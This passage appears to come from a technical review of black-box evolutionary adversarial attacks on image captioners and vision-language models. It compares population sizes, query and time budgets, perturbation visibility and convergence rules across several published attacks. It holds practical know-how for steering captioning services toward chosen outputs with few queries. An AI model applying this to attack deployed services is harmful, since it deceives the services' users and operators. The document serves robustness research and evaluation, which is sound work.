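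Much of AAA's advantage therefore comes from choosing an easy target. This is legitimate for an attacker who would accept any sentence on a theme, but one who needs a specific sentence should expect a result closer to 0.398. The ablation may also exaggerate the effect, because Zeng and colleagues replaced the listed words with random ones, which could make the target sentences strange as well as unreachable. They don't say whether they gave the grey-box attacks the reachable targets. If they did, 0.433 was an easier result to obtain than 0.398.

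The heatmap contributes less but still helps in all four columns. Without it, the METEOR score on ViT-GPT2 drops to 0.541 at 25 and to 0.461 at 15. This supports narrowing the search more strongly than AICAttack does. AAA limits the mean change, so it can change important regions more if it changes unimportant ones less.

### How visible a mean change of 25 is

A mean change of 25 is about a tenth of the 0 to 255 scale. Random noise drawn uniformly between −50 and +50 changes values by this much on average, and it would be easy to see as grain on a plain wall or a clear sky. AAA concentrates the noise where its heatmap is bright, so with an average heatmap value of 0.35, the brightest pixels can start with changes of up to 71.

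Other attacks on captions change the image much less than AAA does. *CoEvoAttack*, the evolutionary attack of Lin and colleagues, changes values by at most 32 and only within one object. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, the mean change is at most 8. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that changes the caption of a current vision-language model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, with a maximum change of about 13, which is about half of AAA's average change. Unlike AAA, this attack needs gradients.

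Zeng and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible but don't report testing whether people could see them. They acknowledge that larger changes are easier to notice. They report average results only for mean changes of 25 and 15. For one target sentence, they also show attacks with mean changes of 10 and 5, and say that the attack fails when the perturbation is too small. It is therefore unclear how often AAA would work with changes that a casual viewer might miss.

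AICAttack's mean change is far smaller, at most about 0.5, but its altered pixels could stand out as coloured specks. It isn't clear which picture would look more suspicious to a person.

### Other evolutionary attacks

In *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) used differential evolution to draw coloured scratches on photographs, which they submitted to Microsoft's captioning service. This black-box attack predates AAA, which Zeng and colleagues describe as the first on image-to-text models. AAA may still be the first to aim at a chosen sentence using only the caption text.

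A curved scratch has ten variables: six for the positions of three anchor points, one for the strength of the bend and three for the colour. The attack on Microsoft's service used three scratches, so it had at most 30 variables to optimise. Its population of 50 was larger than the number of variables, unlike AAA's.

The service also returned a confidence score with each caption. Jere and colleagues used this score as the fitness, with lower being better. The score can change even when the caption doesn't, which gives the search some guidance between caption changes. But a caption with low confidence may still be correct, so the attack targets errors only indirectly, by making them more likely.

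With at most 2,500 queries, the attack lowered the confidence from 0.87 to 0.25. The service had correctly described a passenger jet in a cloudy sky, but after the attack it described people flying kites. In one case it returned no caption. The test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but Jere and colleagues give no success rate, and their published examples all start from the same photograph of the jet.

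*Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, by Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, attacks NLX-GPT, a related kind of model that names the activity in a photograph and writes a sentence explaining its answer. The attack tries to change the predicted activity but keep the explanation, or the other way round. It alters the picture with ordinary photo filters, such as contrast and sharpness, instead of noise. A genetic algorithm chooses the sequence of filters, and a second evolutionary search sets their strengths. The outer search has 10 individuals and 10 generations, and the inner one has 5 individuals and 3 generations, for a total of roughly 1,500 queries if every sequence gets a full inner search.

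Baia and colleagues also address how different two sentences must be before an attack counts as successful, which both main studies leave open. They asked eleven people to rate pairs of explanations and used the ratings to set a threshold, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.70 between the two sentences' embeddings. This value would not transfer directly to CLIP similarity, which uses a different encoder, but the same procedure would provide a meaningful way to measure the success rate of attacks on captioners.

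The most recent of these attacks, CoEvoAttack, tries to replace one object with another in the model's output for 3,000 COCO images. It keeps nine altered images at a time, improves each with gradients from Florence-2, then selects and breeds the best third. It also evolves a set of text embeddings near the name of the original object and uses them to push the image away from that meaning.

With a maximum change of 32, CoEvoAttack succeeded on 70.7% of Florence-2's captions. The same images changed 68.9% of UnifiedIO-2's captions and 49.1% of OFA's, although the attack had no access to either model's gradients. Attack-Bard, a gradient attack, did better on captions alone, succeeding on 93.5% of Florence-2's. However, in Lin and colleagues' tests, a single CoEvoAttack image misled the model on all four tasks 44.3% of the time, compared with 21.3% for Attack-Bard.

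Their ablation separates the gradient steps from the evolutionary search. Gradient steps within the object's region changed 60.1% of Florence-2's captions. Evolving only the text embeddings changed 60.9%, and evolving only the images 62.0%. Evolving both changed 70.7%. Evolution therefore adds about ten percentage points on captions, but most of the success comes from gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

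In the same experiments, CoEvoAttack's success on captions rose from 70.7% to 79.0% when it could change the whole image instead of just the object. This is consistent with AAA's results because the two attacks limit changes differently. CoEvoAttack limits the change to each pixel value, so excluding most of the image reduces the total change available. AAA limits the mean change, so it can concentrate the same total change on fewer pixels.

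### Separating the search from the noise

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong caption, and random noise can do that too. Li and colleagues don't test how much evolution contributes, which would require submitting as many random perturbations as the attack does, at the same size, and keeping the worst caption. Their random-pixel version still evolves the colours, so it measures how much attention helps but not how much the search does.

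AAA needs a similar test because its target words come from captions that the captioner produced for altered versions of the same photograph. The first search may already have found an image with a caption close to the eventual target, particularly for a simple sentence like the one about the bird. Zeng and colleagues don't report how close those captions came, so it is hard to know how much of the final score comes from the second search.

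One correctly reproduced target sentence is enough to prove that an attacker can steer a captioner without gradients. The failure with the giraffe sentence proves much less, because a larger population, a longer search or a better fitness formula might have produced it. A low success rate doesn't show that a captioner is safe, because it measures only one attack with one budget.

The victim models in the two main studies are also fairly old and produce short captions. Newer models often produce several sentences, which gives an attacker more places to introduce an error but makes an exact target harder to reach. CoEvoAttack shows that evolutionary search can be useful against newer models when gradients are available for one of them. It does not show how well a search would work with access only to captions.

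## Measurements of population size against computing cost

The most direct evidence on population size comes from Zeng and colleagues, who ran AAA's main search with several population sizes on the same target sentence. CLIP text similarity to the target levelled off at about 0.8 with 10 individuals and about 0.9 with 20. Larger populations reached 1.0, and the captioner produced exactly the target sentence. They write that sizes "larger than 40" gave an exact match, so it is slightly unclear whether 40 itself did. They chose 40 because larger populations take longer per generation and need more hardware.

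The raw similarities understate the differences. Unaltered images have an average similarity of 0.64, so 0.8 is only about 44% of the way from that average to an exact match, and 0.9 is about 72%.

### Seconds and queries

Zeng and colleagues also timed one generation at six population sizes, on a computer with three graphics cards (GPUs). The other columns in the table are calculated from these times. The last two assume that an attacker makes 4,000 queries and that scoring the starting population takes as long as any other generation.

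| Population size | Seconds per generation | Seconds per query | Rounds in 4,000 queries | Seconds for 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.041 | 400 | 164 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.033 | 200 | 130 |
| 40 | 1.14 | 0.029 | 100 | 114 |
| 60 | 1.65 | 0.028 | 67 | 110 |
| 80 | 2.14 | 0.027 | 50 | 107 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 0.026 | 40 | 102 |

The times per generation lie close to a straight line:

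seconds per generation ≈ 0.17 + 0.024 × NP

Each generation takes a fixed time of about 0.17 seconds, plus about 0.024 seconds per individual. A larger population spreads the fixed time over more queries, so the time per query falls, though never below 0.024 seconds. Most of this reduction comes at small population sizes, with an increase from 10 to 40 individuals cutting the fixed time per query by three quarters.

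With 4,000 queries, a population of 10 runs for 399 generations after the starting one and takes 164 seconds, while a population of 40 runs for 99 and takes 114 seconds. If only running time matters, 40 individuals are the better choice as long as they need no more than about 1.4 times as many queries to reach the same result. Going from 40 to 100 is harder to justify, because it saves time only if the larger population needs no more than about 1.1 times as many queries.

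If the captioning service charges per image or limits the number of queries, the time saved by batching doesn't help. Both populations use the same number of queries, so the choice between them depends on whether 40 individuals over 99 generations find a better image than 10 individuals over 399.

The sweep doesn't answer that question because it compares populations after equal numbers of generations. After 50 generations, a population of 10 has used 510 queries, a population of 40 has used 2,040 and a population of 100 has used 5,100. Larger populations would look better in this comparison even if every query were equally useful. The flat curves at 0.8 and 0.9 suggest the small populations were stuck, but those populations might have improved again with as many queries as the larger ones.

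The attacker could also split the 4,000 queries into four runs, each with 10 individuals and 99 generations, and keep the best image. If small populations often get stuck in different places, restarting may work as well as using one large population. Zeng and colleagues don't report testing this.

Another weakness is that the sweep uses only one target sentence. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the runs, so an unlucky run might explain some of the gap between populations of 10 and 20. The sentence was probably easy too. With 40 individuals and a mean change of 25, the average similarity in the main experiment was 0.952, not 1.0, so some targets were harder. On those targets, 80 or 100 individuals might have done better than 40, but the sweep can't show this because all the larger populations reached the maximum score.

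The total time and number of queries an attack needs are also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues report that AAA took 151 seconds to reach a similarity of 0.951 in one comparison. At 1.14 seconds per generation, that allows about 132 generations, or 5,300 queries. Elsewhere they report an average of about 46 generations to converge, which would take 53 seconds and 1,900 queries. The longer time may include the word-collecting search, or the image may have been harder to attack.

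### Sweeps that count queries

Alzantot and colleagues chose a much smaller population for GenAttack, their attack on image classifiers. They tried several sizes on 20 images and recorded the average number of generations and queries until the attack succeeded. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries. They settled on six individuals as a reasonable balance.

This experiment is better evidence than the AAA sweep about how many queries an attack needs, because Alzantot and colleagues continued each run until it succeeded and counted the queries it had used. It also covers 20 images instead of one target sentence. However, they show the results only as a plot, don't say which dataset the 20 images came from, and used the same population size for all their later experiments, from small handwritten digits to large photographs.

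With a population of six, GenAttack needs many rounds. Its median successful attack on CIFAR-10 took 804 queries, or about 134 rounds. On ImageNet the median was 11,081 queries, or about 1,850 rounds. That many rounds is practical if the classifier answers in milliseconds. If a remote service takes two seconds to answer, 1,850 rounds would take about an hour, even if the attacker could submit all six images at once.

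*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared four population-based attacks that changed words in film reviews to make a text classifier misjudge them. Each attack was run with 4 and with 30 individuals, with 2,000 queries per review in both cases. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer by replacing fewer than 25% of the words.

| Attack | Output it uses | Success with 4 | Words changed with 4 | Success with 30 | Words changed with 30 |
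|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | probabilities | 88.2% | 9.4% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Particle swarm | probabilities | 75.6% | 6.4% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| HLBB (genetic algorithm) | label only | 65.3% | 4.5% | 77.0% | 4.8% |
| TextHacker | label only | 81.5% | 3.4% | 80.6% | 4.7% |

For the first genetic algorithm, a population of four individuals had more than double the success rate of a population of 30. Yu and colleagues explain that 30 individuals use so many queries per generation that the search ends before it has explored enough. But the smaller population's attacks also changed nearly three times as many words, which made them more visible, so the result doesn't show that four individuals are better overall.

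Unlike the other attacks, the two that use only the classifier's label first replace words at random until the classifier gives a wrong answer, then use the population to undo as many changes as possible. Their success rate therefore depends less on the number of generations, and HLBB did better with 30 individuals than with 4.

TextHacker's success rate barely changed with population size. In each round, it combines pairs of texts and then tries up to eight small changes on every text. With a population of 4, a round takes about 48 queries, so 2,000 queries allow roughly 40 rounds. With a population of 30, a round takes about 360 queries, which leaves five or six rounds. The smaller population mainly helped TextHacker find attacks that changed fewer words.

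These results show that the best population size can depend on the algorithm even when the victim model, the data and the number of queries are the same. The results don't apply directly to captioners, because replacing words with synonyms from a short list is very different from changing pixel values.

### A population that uses gradients

CoEvoAttack, the gradient-based hybrid by Lin and colleagues, is the third image attack with a published sweep. It evolves two populations, for example to make a model mistake a cat for a dog.

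The first population consists of text embeddings close to the embedding of the original object's name. Fitness is higher for embeddings that match the object in the clean photograph about as well as the original name does, stay close to that name and differ from the target name. In each of 20 rounds, the attack keeps the best third, randomly alters them and blends pairs of them. The result is a set of embeddings that all mean roughly "cat".

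The second population consists of perturbations within the object's region. For each perturbation, the attack calculates

loss = 1 − sim(z, e⁺) + (h/K) × Σₖ sim(z, eₖ⁻)

Here z is the model's internal representation of the altered object, e⁺ is the embedding of the target name, and the K embeddings eₖ⁻ come from the first population. The function sim measures similarity, and h = 0.2 sets how strongly the attack pushes the image away from the original meaning. The attack updates each perturbation with a gradient step that lowers its loss. It then keeps the best third and refills the population with mutated and blended copies. It repeats these steps for 100 iterations.

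Lin and colleagues varied the size of one population while keeping the other at nine. The table shows the share of 3,000 images that misled Florence-2 on all four tasks: captioning, object detection, naming the object in a region, and locating an object.

| Size of the varied population | Varying the perturbations | Varying the text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.432 | 0.435 |
| 9 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
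| 12 | 0.435 | 0.439 |
| 15 | 0.437 | 0.429 |

Nine has the highest value in both columns. Lin and colleagues suggest that smaller populations lack diversity and larger ones contain redundant candidates. The differences are too small to support this explanation. For a success rate of 0.44 on 3,000 images, the standard error is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 3,000) ≈ 0.009

If all seven settings in the table had the same true success rate and each were tested on its own random sample of 3,000 images, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about 0.024. The actual gap is 0.014. Using the same images for every setting makes the comparison more precise, but the results for each image would be needed to judge by how much. The success rates on captions alone are even closer, between 0.701 and 0.709.

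This sweep also gives each population the same number of iterations. Fifteen perturbations need 1,500 gradient calculations and six need 600, but the extra calculations brought no clear benefit. On this evidence, an attacker who wanted to limit computation would choose six.

One reason may be that the perturbation population contributes little to this measure. With evolved text embeddings, adding a population of nine raised the four-task success rate only from 0.440 to 0.443. Without evolved text, the same population raised it from 0.311 to 0.414. Several perturbations can therefore help, but there is no sign that 15 are better than 6.

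The text embeddings may have little room to improve. The original name already receives no penalty on two of the three parts of the fitness formula, because it matches itself perfectly. The search must also stay within a small distance of that name, so a larger population would probably find similar embeddings.

### Why the chosen sizes differ

Population sizes in other attacks on image classifiers range from a handful to hundreds. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) uses five individuals because a larger population would take more time. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) uses 25 in CMA-ES, a method that learns which variables to change together. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use 500 for all seven methods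 they compare.

| Attack | Population size | Numbers per individual | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, one pixel | 400 | 5 | class probabilities |
| Jere and colleagues, scratches | 50 | up to 30 | confidence in the caption |
| *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* | 25 | 3,072 | class probabilities |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 6 | 3,072 on CIFAR-10 | class probabilities |
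| Zarzecki and Arabas | 500 | 3,072 or 150,528 | class probabilities |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | 196,608 | caption text |
| Lin and colleagues | 9 | pixels of one object | gradients |

The population size doesn't rise with the number of variables, and the rule of ten individuals per variable clearly had little influence on the sizes chosen. Researchers can reduce the number of variables instead of enlarging the population. The CMA-ES attack evolves a 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and enlarges it to 224 by 224, which cuts the number of variables from 150,528 to 3,072.

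Much of the difference between the population sizes of 6 and 40 comes from how computation was measured. Alzantot and colleagues counted queries, which favours small populations unless the extra individuals reduce the number of generations enough. Zeng and colleagues measured generations and seconds, which favours larger populations. If they had counted the queries needed to reach a fixed similarity, they might have chosen a different size from the same experiment.

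Gradients reduce the need for a large population because each individual can improve without being compared with the others. In CoEvoAttack, even a single perturbation would improve steadily. AAA instead takes the direction of every change from differences between individuals, and a very small population has few such differences.

The type of fitness matters too, because fitness scores based on captions tie far more often than those based on class probabilities. If each new image has a 5% chance of changing the caption, a generation of six has a 26% chance of producing at least one new caption, and a generation of 40 has an 87% chance. The larger generation also uses more queries, so it has no advantage per query. But it produces two new captions on average, so the attacker can compare them before the population starts moving towards the better one. With six individuals, the search usually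 has to follow the first new caption it finds.

A small population is also more practical when it starts with good images. The microbial attack starts from images that were made using a different classifier's gradients and already fool that classifier. Five such images may be more useful than hundreds of random ones.

Zarzecki and Arabas gave every method the same resources, a population of 500 and a maximum of 500 iterations, so the population size shouldn't be read as a recommendation. These settings allow about 250,000 queries per run. With changes of up to 51 on the 0 to 255 scale and no penalty for larger perturbations, standard DE fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 59.7% of images. The average time to the first success was 1.0, with no variation. The paper labels this as a number of queries, but it is more likely a number of iterations. If so, every successful run succeeded in the first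 iteration, later iterations never turned a failure into a success, and the population served mainly as a large batch of random guesses.

### Memory and parallel evaluation

Zeng and colleagues give hardware as one reason they used no more than 40 individuals. The images need little memory. At four bytes per number, one individual takes about 0.8 megabytes, so 100 parents and their 100 children would take about 160 megabytes, and each of the three GPUs had 11 gigabytes. Most of the memory probably went to the captioner, which needs space for its weights and for intermediate results from every image it processes at once.

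An attacker who queries a remote service doesn't have this problem, because the provider runs the captioner and the attacker only has to store and breed the images. The measured 0.024 seconds per individual is mostly the time taken to run the captioner on the researchers' own computer, so a real attacker would have to replace it with the service's response time and price.

Memory is a bigger concern for attacks that use gradients, because calculating a gradient requires storing the intermediate results from many layers. Lin and colleagues used two virtual GPUs with 48 gigabytes each and acknowledge that maintaining both populations requires more computing. An attacker with less memory could process the individuals one at a time, but the attack would take longer.

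CMA-ES has a different memory problem because its standard form stores a number for every pair of variables, regardless of the population size. For 3,072 variables this is about 9.4 million numbers, which is manageable. For AAA's 196,608 variables it would be about 39 billion, or 155 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Parallel evaluation saves the most time when each query is slow. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) describes parallel evaluation as a major advantage of evolutionary attacks, because the individuals in a generation don't depend on one another. If a service takes two seconds to answer and accepts a whole generation at once, 4,000 queries take 800 seconds with 10 individuals, 200 seconds with 40 and 80 seconds with 100. If the service accepts only one image at a time, the queries take 8,000 seconds at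 any of these population sizes.

Zeng and colleagues' times show only modest gains from parallel evaluation. A generation of 100 took more than six times as long as a generation of 10, but the two would have taken about the same time if the GPUs had processed every individual at once. The computer was probably already close to its limit with small batches, so a faster machine could make populations of 80 or 100 more attractive without changing the attack.

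### Changing the population size during a run

The best population size may also change during the search. Early on, a large population can cover many different perturbations. Later, when the individuals have converged on a promising image, a smaller population can improve it over more generations. A simple schedule shrinks the population in proportion to the queries used, removing the individuals with the worst fitness.

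Suppose the population shrinks steadily from 100 to 10 over 4,000 queries. The number of generations is approximately

4,000 / (100 − 10) × ln(100/10) ≈ 102

This is almost the same as for a constant population of 40, and by Zeng and colleagues' times it would also take about 114 seconds. The attacker gets a broad initial search and a long final phase without extra computing time. However, removing individuals may also remove the diversity that differential evolution needs to generate its steps. If most captions tie, fitness is also a poor basis for choosing which individuals to remove.

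An attacker can also start with a small population and restart with twice as many individuals whenever the search stalls. Runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 individuals with 25 generations each would use 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries, or 3,750 in total. An easy target might need only the first 250. For a hard target, the earlier runs together use fewer queries than the last one. This strategy requires a reliable way to recognise a stalled search, which is difficult when the caption can stay the same for many generations.

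*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to find realistic wrinkles that make CLIP misclassify a picture, then tests the wrinkled pictures on captioners. The population size stays fixed, and every generation includes some new random individuals. If the search stalls for a set number of generations, the algorithm keeps the best individuals and replaces some of the others with new ones. This adds diversity without increasing the computation per generation.

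AAA, GenAttack and CoEvoAttack all keep the population size constant, so the evidence that changing it helps comes from general optimisation problems, not from these attacks.

### What a fair sweep would hold fixed

A fair sweep would give every population size the same total number of queries, including those for the starting population, and record the best result so far throughout the run. This would show whether a small population is better after 1,000 queries and a large one after 4,000. Researchers should report time separately, with the hardware and batch size, because an attacker may care about queries or time.

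Researchers comparing population sizes must also use the same perturbation limit for each size and enforce it in every generation. At 4,000 queries, a population of 10 runs for four times as many generations as a population of 40, so its perturbations have more chances to grow. Yu and colleagues' results show how misleading a success rate can be when one population makes much larger changes to the image than another.

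Every population size should be tested on the same photographs and target sentences, with the same tie rule and fitness formula and several random starts. A scale factor and crossover rate that suit 40 individuals may not suit 10, so it would be fairest to tune them separately for each size, with equal effort, and then test on new images. Lin and colleagues instead chose a population size of nine using the same 3,000 images as for their main results, which slightly favours that setting.

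The comparison also needs a random-noise test, which the main captioner studies lack. *PromptEvolver* (2026), which searches for text prompts that recreate a given image, includes a simple example of such a baseline. Its evolutionary search starts with 10 prompts and runs for five generations, while the comparison method generates 60 prompts at once, so both evaluate 60. The equivalent for a captioner would be 4,000 random perturbations. If the evolutionary search does no better than these, there is little reason to tune its population size.

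Such an experiment would be feasible. With 400 images per population size and success rates near 50%, the difference between two sizes would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference would be clear. Testing populations of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100, with one random start and 4,000 queries per image, would take 8 million queries. This would take about 69 hours at the speeds that Zeng and colleagues measured on their computer.

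## How convergence is measured

Comparing population sizes fairly requires a rule for when to end each run. Many researchers run a search until it has "converged", but they use the word for three different events: the attack succeeds, the best fitness stops improving, or the population loses its diversity. Broadly, convergence means that improvement has stopped for any reason, but specialists in evolutionary computation often mean only the loss of diversity. The three events can happen in any order. A search may find the target caption while its images still differ widely, or it may end with 40 nearly identical images that all produce the wrong caption.

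### A test for each event

An attack succeeds when the caption meets a threshold chosen before the run. In a targeted attack, this could be an exact match (a CLIP distance of 0) or a minimum similarity to the target caption. If the captioner picks its words at random, one matching caption may be luck. Alzantot and colleagues faced this problem with a defence that randomly altered images before classification, so they counted a success only if the classifier gave the target class three times in a row. An image that gets the target class half the time passes this test once in eight attempts on average.

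To test whether improvement has ended, the attacker counts the generations since the best fitness last improved and stops at a set limit, often called the patience. The right limit depends on how rare improvements are. If each new image has probability q of beating the best so far, n new images in a row all fail with probability

(1 − q)^n

With 40 individuals and q = 0.001, the chance of seeing no improvement is 67% over 10 generations, 37% over 25 and 5% over 75. A patience of 10 would therefore probably end this search before its next improvement.

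If each new individual has the same chance q of improving on the best so far, then after n failures in a row, q is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten generations of 40 individuals without an improvement are 400 failures, so the attacker has learned only that improvements are probably rarer than 1 in 133.

After 100 generations without improvement, GenAttack makes smaller mutations but keeps searching. On large photographs, it stops only when it succeeds or reaches a limit of 1,000,000 queries.

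Diversity has two common measures. The spread of fitness is the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which the attacker already has. The spread of the images themselves is

D = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of colour value i across the population and n is the number of colour values. Calculating D takes no queries. In AAA, with a mean change of 25, the starting noise gives a D of about 25/√3, or 14 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. If D falls well below 1, rounding to whole-number colours makes most of the images nearly identical.

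D can stay high after the search has stopped exploring, because colour values that don't affect the caption can remain spread out. It helps to calculate D separately for the region that the heatmap marks as important.

### SciPy's stopping rule

SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a differential evolution function that stops when

standard deviation of fitness ≤ atol + tol × |mean fitness|

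By default, tol is 0.01 and atol is 0, so the search stops when the standard deviation is at most 1% of the mean. It also stops after 1,000 generations, or when a user-supplied function (a callback) returns True.

The rule measures only the spread of fitness, which is a poor sign of convergence when fitness is computed from captions. Suppose all 40 starting images and their first 40 children get the original caption, which is at a distance of 0.36 from the target. The standard deviation of fitness is then 0, below the limit of 0.0036, so the search stops after one generation and 80 queries, even though the images are as varied as they were at the start.

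Near the target, the rule can be too strict. If 39 images match the target exactly and one is at a distance of 0.02, the mean is 0.0005 and the limit is 0.000005. The standard deviation is about 0.003, so the search continues even though the attack has succeeded. Setting atol to a small positive number would fix this.

Whether the search counts as converged also depends on how the attacker defines the fitness. SciPy minimises, so the fitness could be the CLIP distance, 1 − s, or the negative similarity, −s. Both rank the images identically. But if the similarities average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the limit on the standard deviation is 0.0005 for the distance and 0.0095 for the negative similarity. The same population therefore stops the search only when the fitness is the negative similarity.

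The "success" field in SciPy's output shows how the run ended, not whether the attack worked. It is True if the spread rule ended the run and False if a callback did. A run that a callback stopped because it had found the wanted caption is therefore marked False, while a run that converged with the original caption unchanged is marked True.

After the search stops, the function by default tries to refine the best individual with a gradient method. Estimating a single gradient for one of AAA's images would take nearly 200,000 queries, so an attacker should switch this step off.

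torchattacks, a library of attacks on image classifiers, avoids these problems in its version of the one-pixel attack. It sets atol to −1, which makes the right-hand side of the rule negative. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the rule never applies. Instead, a callback tests the best image after each generation and ends the run if that image fools the classifier. Otherwise the run continues to a fixed limit. The default settings are only 10 individuals and 10 generations, or about 110 queries plus the callback's tests, compared with up to 40,400 in the original attack. If an attack fails with these defaults, the likeliest reason is that it stopped too early.

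### Reading a convergence curve

A convergence curve plots fitness against generations or queries, usually with one line for the best individual and one for the population's average. In standard differential evolution, neither the best nor the average fitness can get worse, but in GenAttack the average can, because only the best individual is certain to survive.

Zeng and colleagues published fitness curves for AAA with and without the attention heatmap, for both of their captioners. Fitness is the CLIP distance, so lower is better. The solid line shows the best individual and the dashed line shows the average. To keep the perturbation size equal, the version without the heatmap starts with a proportionally smaller range of changes everywhere. They conclude that the heatmap makes the population converge faster and better.

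"Faster" and "better" convergence need separate checks. For speed, one can compare when each solid line crosses a chosen fitness value, such as 0.1. One can judge quality by comparing the solid lines after an equal number of queries. The generation at which a line goes flat is a poor measure of speed, since a search can also level off early because it is stuck, as the genetic algorithm did in another test.

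The gap between the solid and dashed lines shows how far the rest of the population lags behind the best individual. When one image gets a better caption, the solid line drops at once and the dashed line falls only slightly. The gap then closes as other individuals reach captions of similar quality. A closed gap means the individuals have similar fitness, but their pixels may still be very different.

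The values in this table are invented. They describe a targeted attack on a photograph whose original caption is at a distance of 0.36 from the target.

| Best fitness | Average fitness | Spread of the images (D) | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 14 | all images still get the original caption |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 12 | a few images have a better caption |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 9 | all images have reached the better caption |
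| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.3 | premature convergence |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 12, with no improvement for 75 generations | stagnation |
| 0 | 0.05 | 9 | success, with a varied population |

The gap is zero in three of these rows, but only one of them shows premature convergence. Readers can't distinguish the three from the fitness lines alone, so a paper that includes a fitness curve should also plot D.

A flat solid line is just as ambiguous, because the population may be crossing a caption plateau and getting closer to a new caption. The next improvement then comes as a sudden drop.

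Researchers who run the captioner on their own computer could check whether a search with flat fitness has stalled. They have access to the word probabilities and could record the probability of the target caption without letting the search use it. If that probability rises while the fitness is flat, the search is still making progress.

### AAA's 46 generations and 151 seconds

Zeng and colleagues define the number of iterations as the number of generations the main search takes to reach its best fitness. AAA averages 46.47 iterations, with a standard deviation of 37.11.

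The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that the fitness would no longer improve. The pseudo-code loops over generations without a stopping rule, and the flowchart in the conference slides by Zeng and colleagues has a box labelled "Stop?" with no criterion. They may have run every search for a fixed number of generations and noted the last improvement. In that case, the average depends on the length of the runs, because a run of 100 generations can't record an improvement in generation 150.

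The standard deviation is nearly as large as the average of 46 generations, so some searches must have taken far longer than average. An attacker who stopped every run at 46 generations would cut those searches off. If the figures come from ten runs, the standard error of the average is about 12 generations.

The average of 46.47 generations takes 53 seconds at 1.14 seconds per generation. In a comparison of attack times, AAA took 151 seconds on one image, nearly three times as long. That image reached a CLIP similarity of 0.951, compared with an average of 0.952 in the main experiment, so the extra time didn't produce a better result.

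The word-collecting search, Ask, may account for part of the difference. The remaining 98 seconds would cover about 86 generations of it, if each takes as long as a generation of the main search. The heatmap can't account for much, since AAA calculates it only once. Zeng and colleagues describe the 151 seconds as the time to generate one adversarial sample and don't say whether it includes these earlier stages. If the image instead needed more generations of the main search than usual, its total of about 132 would be 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

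Convergence time also depends on the score used. Measured by METEOR, AAA took 179 seconds to reach its best score, 0.75. The faster of the two grey-box attacks took 29 seconds by CLIP similarity and 62 seconds by METEOR. If AAA's two times come from the same run, the caption was still changing about 25 generations after CLIP similarity had reached 0.951.

It is still unclear which number is right, but an attacker starting from nothing must also run Ask, so 53 seconds underestimates the time the whole attack takes.

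### AICAttack's five generations

Li and colleagues tested AICAttack on 1,000 COCO images with different numbers of generations. The drop in BLEU-2 grew noticeably between three and five generations, then fluctuated up to ten, the longest run they describe. They call performance beyond five generations stable.

The fluctuation is odd because AICAttack replaces its best image only with one that has a lower BLEU score, so extra generations within a single run can't raise the score. The results for different numbers of generations probably come from separate runs, or the search minimises a slightly different version of BLEU from the one in the plot. If the runs were separate, the plot mixes the effect of extra generations with random variation between runs.

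Random variation in the average BLEU-2 score could hide a real improvement in the attack. Suppose that five more generations gave 20 more of the 1,000 images a wrong caption and lowered BLEU-2 by 0.3 for each. The average would fall by only a further 0.006, which is easy to miss in a fluctuating line.

However, a large gain would have been visible. Going from five generations to ten nearly doubles the number of images tested, from 6 × NP to 11 × NP, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that the average damage grows slowly, if at all, over that range.

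It is much weaker evidence that the search has converged. Li and colleagues don't report how varied the population was, and five generations are very few for individuals made of 2,500 or 5,000 numbers. Many of the images may have been on caption plateaus that a longer search would have escaped. The captions were also far from fully wrong by BLEU. In the main experiment on COCO, the attack lowered the score of Show, Attend and Tell from 0.50 to about 0.32.

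It seems more likely that the search was stopped early, but checking this would require running it for 50 or 100 generations on the same images with the same random starts. That would have been feasible, since Li and colleagues ran a competing particle swarm search for 50 iterations.

### Why one curve is weak evidence

Because DE relies on random numbers, two runs on the same photograph can give very different curves. SciPy lets the user fix the random seed, the number from which the program generates all the others. This makes a curve repeatable, but the run that produced it may still have been unusually lucky.

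Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of a search's success rate. If all ten succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, since a search with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Averaging the runs can also make sudden drops look like steady progress. Suppose ten searches each fall straight from 0.36 to 0, one after 5 generations, the next after 10, and so on up to 50. The average falls by 0.036 every five generations, although no single search improved gradually. Someone who used this average to decide how long to wait for an improvement before stopping a run would expect frequent small improvements and stop most of the runs too soon.

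Averages can also leave out failed attacks. Alzantot and colleagues calculate query counts only from successful attacks, so GenAttack's median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 covers only the 96.5% of images on which it succeeded. The other 3.5% presumably used their full allowance of 100,000 queries each, which adds an average of 3,500 queries per image attacked. An attacker who pays per query would then spend more on the failures than the median suggests the whole attack would cost.

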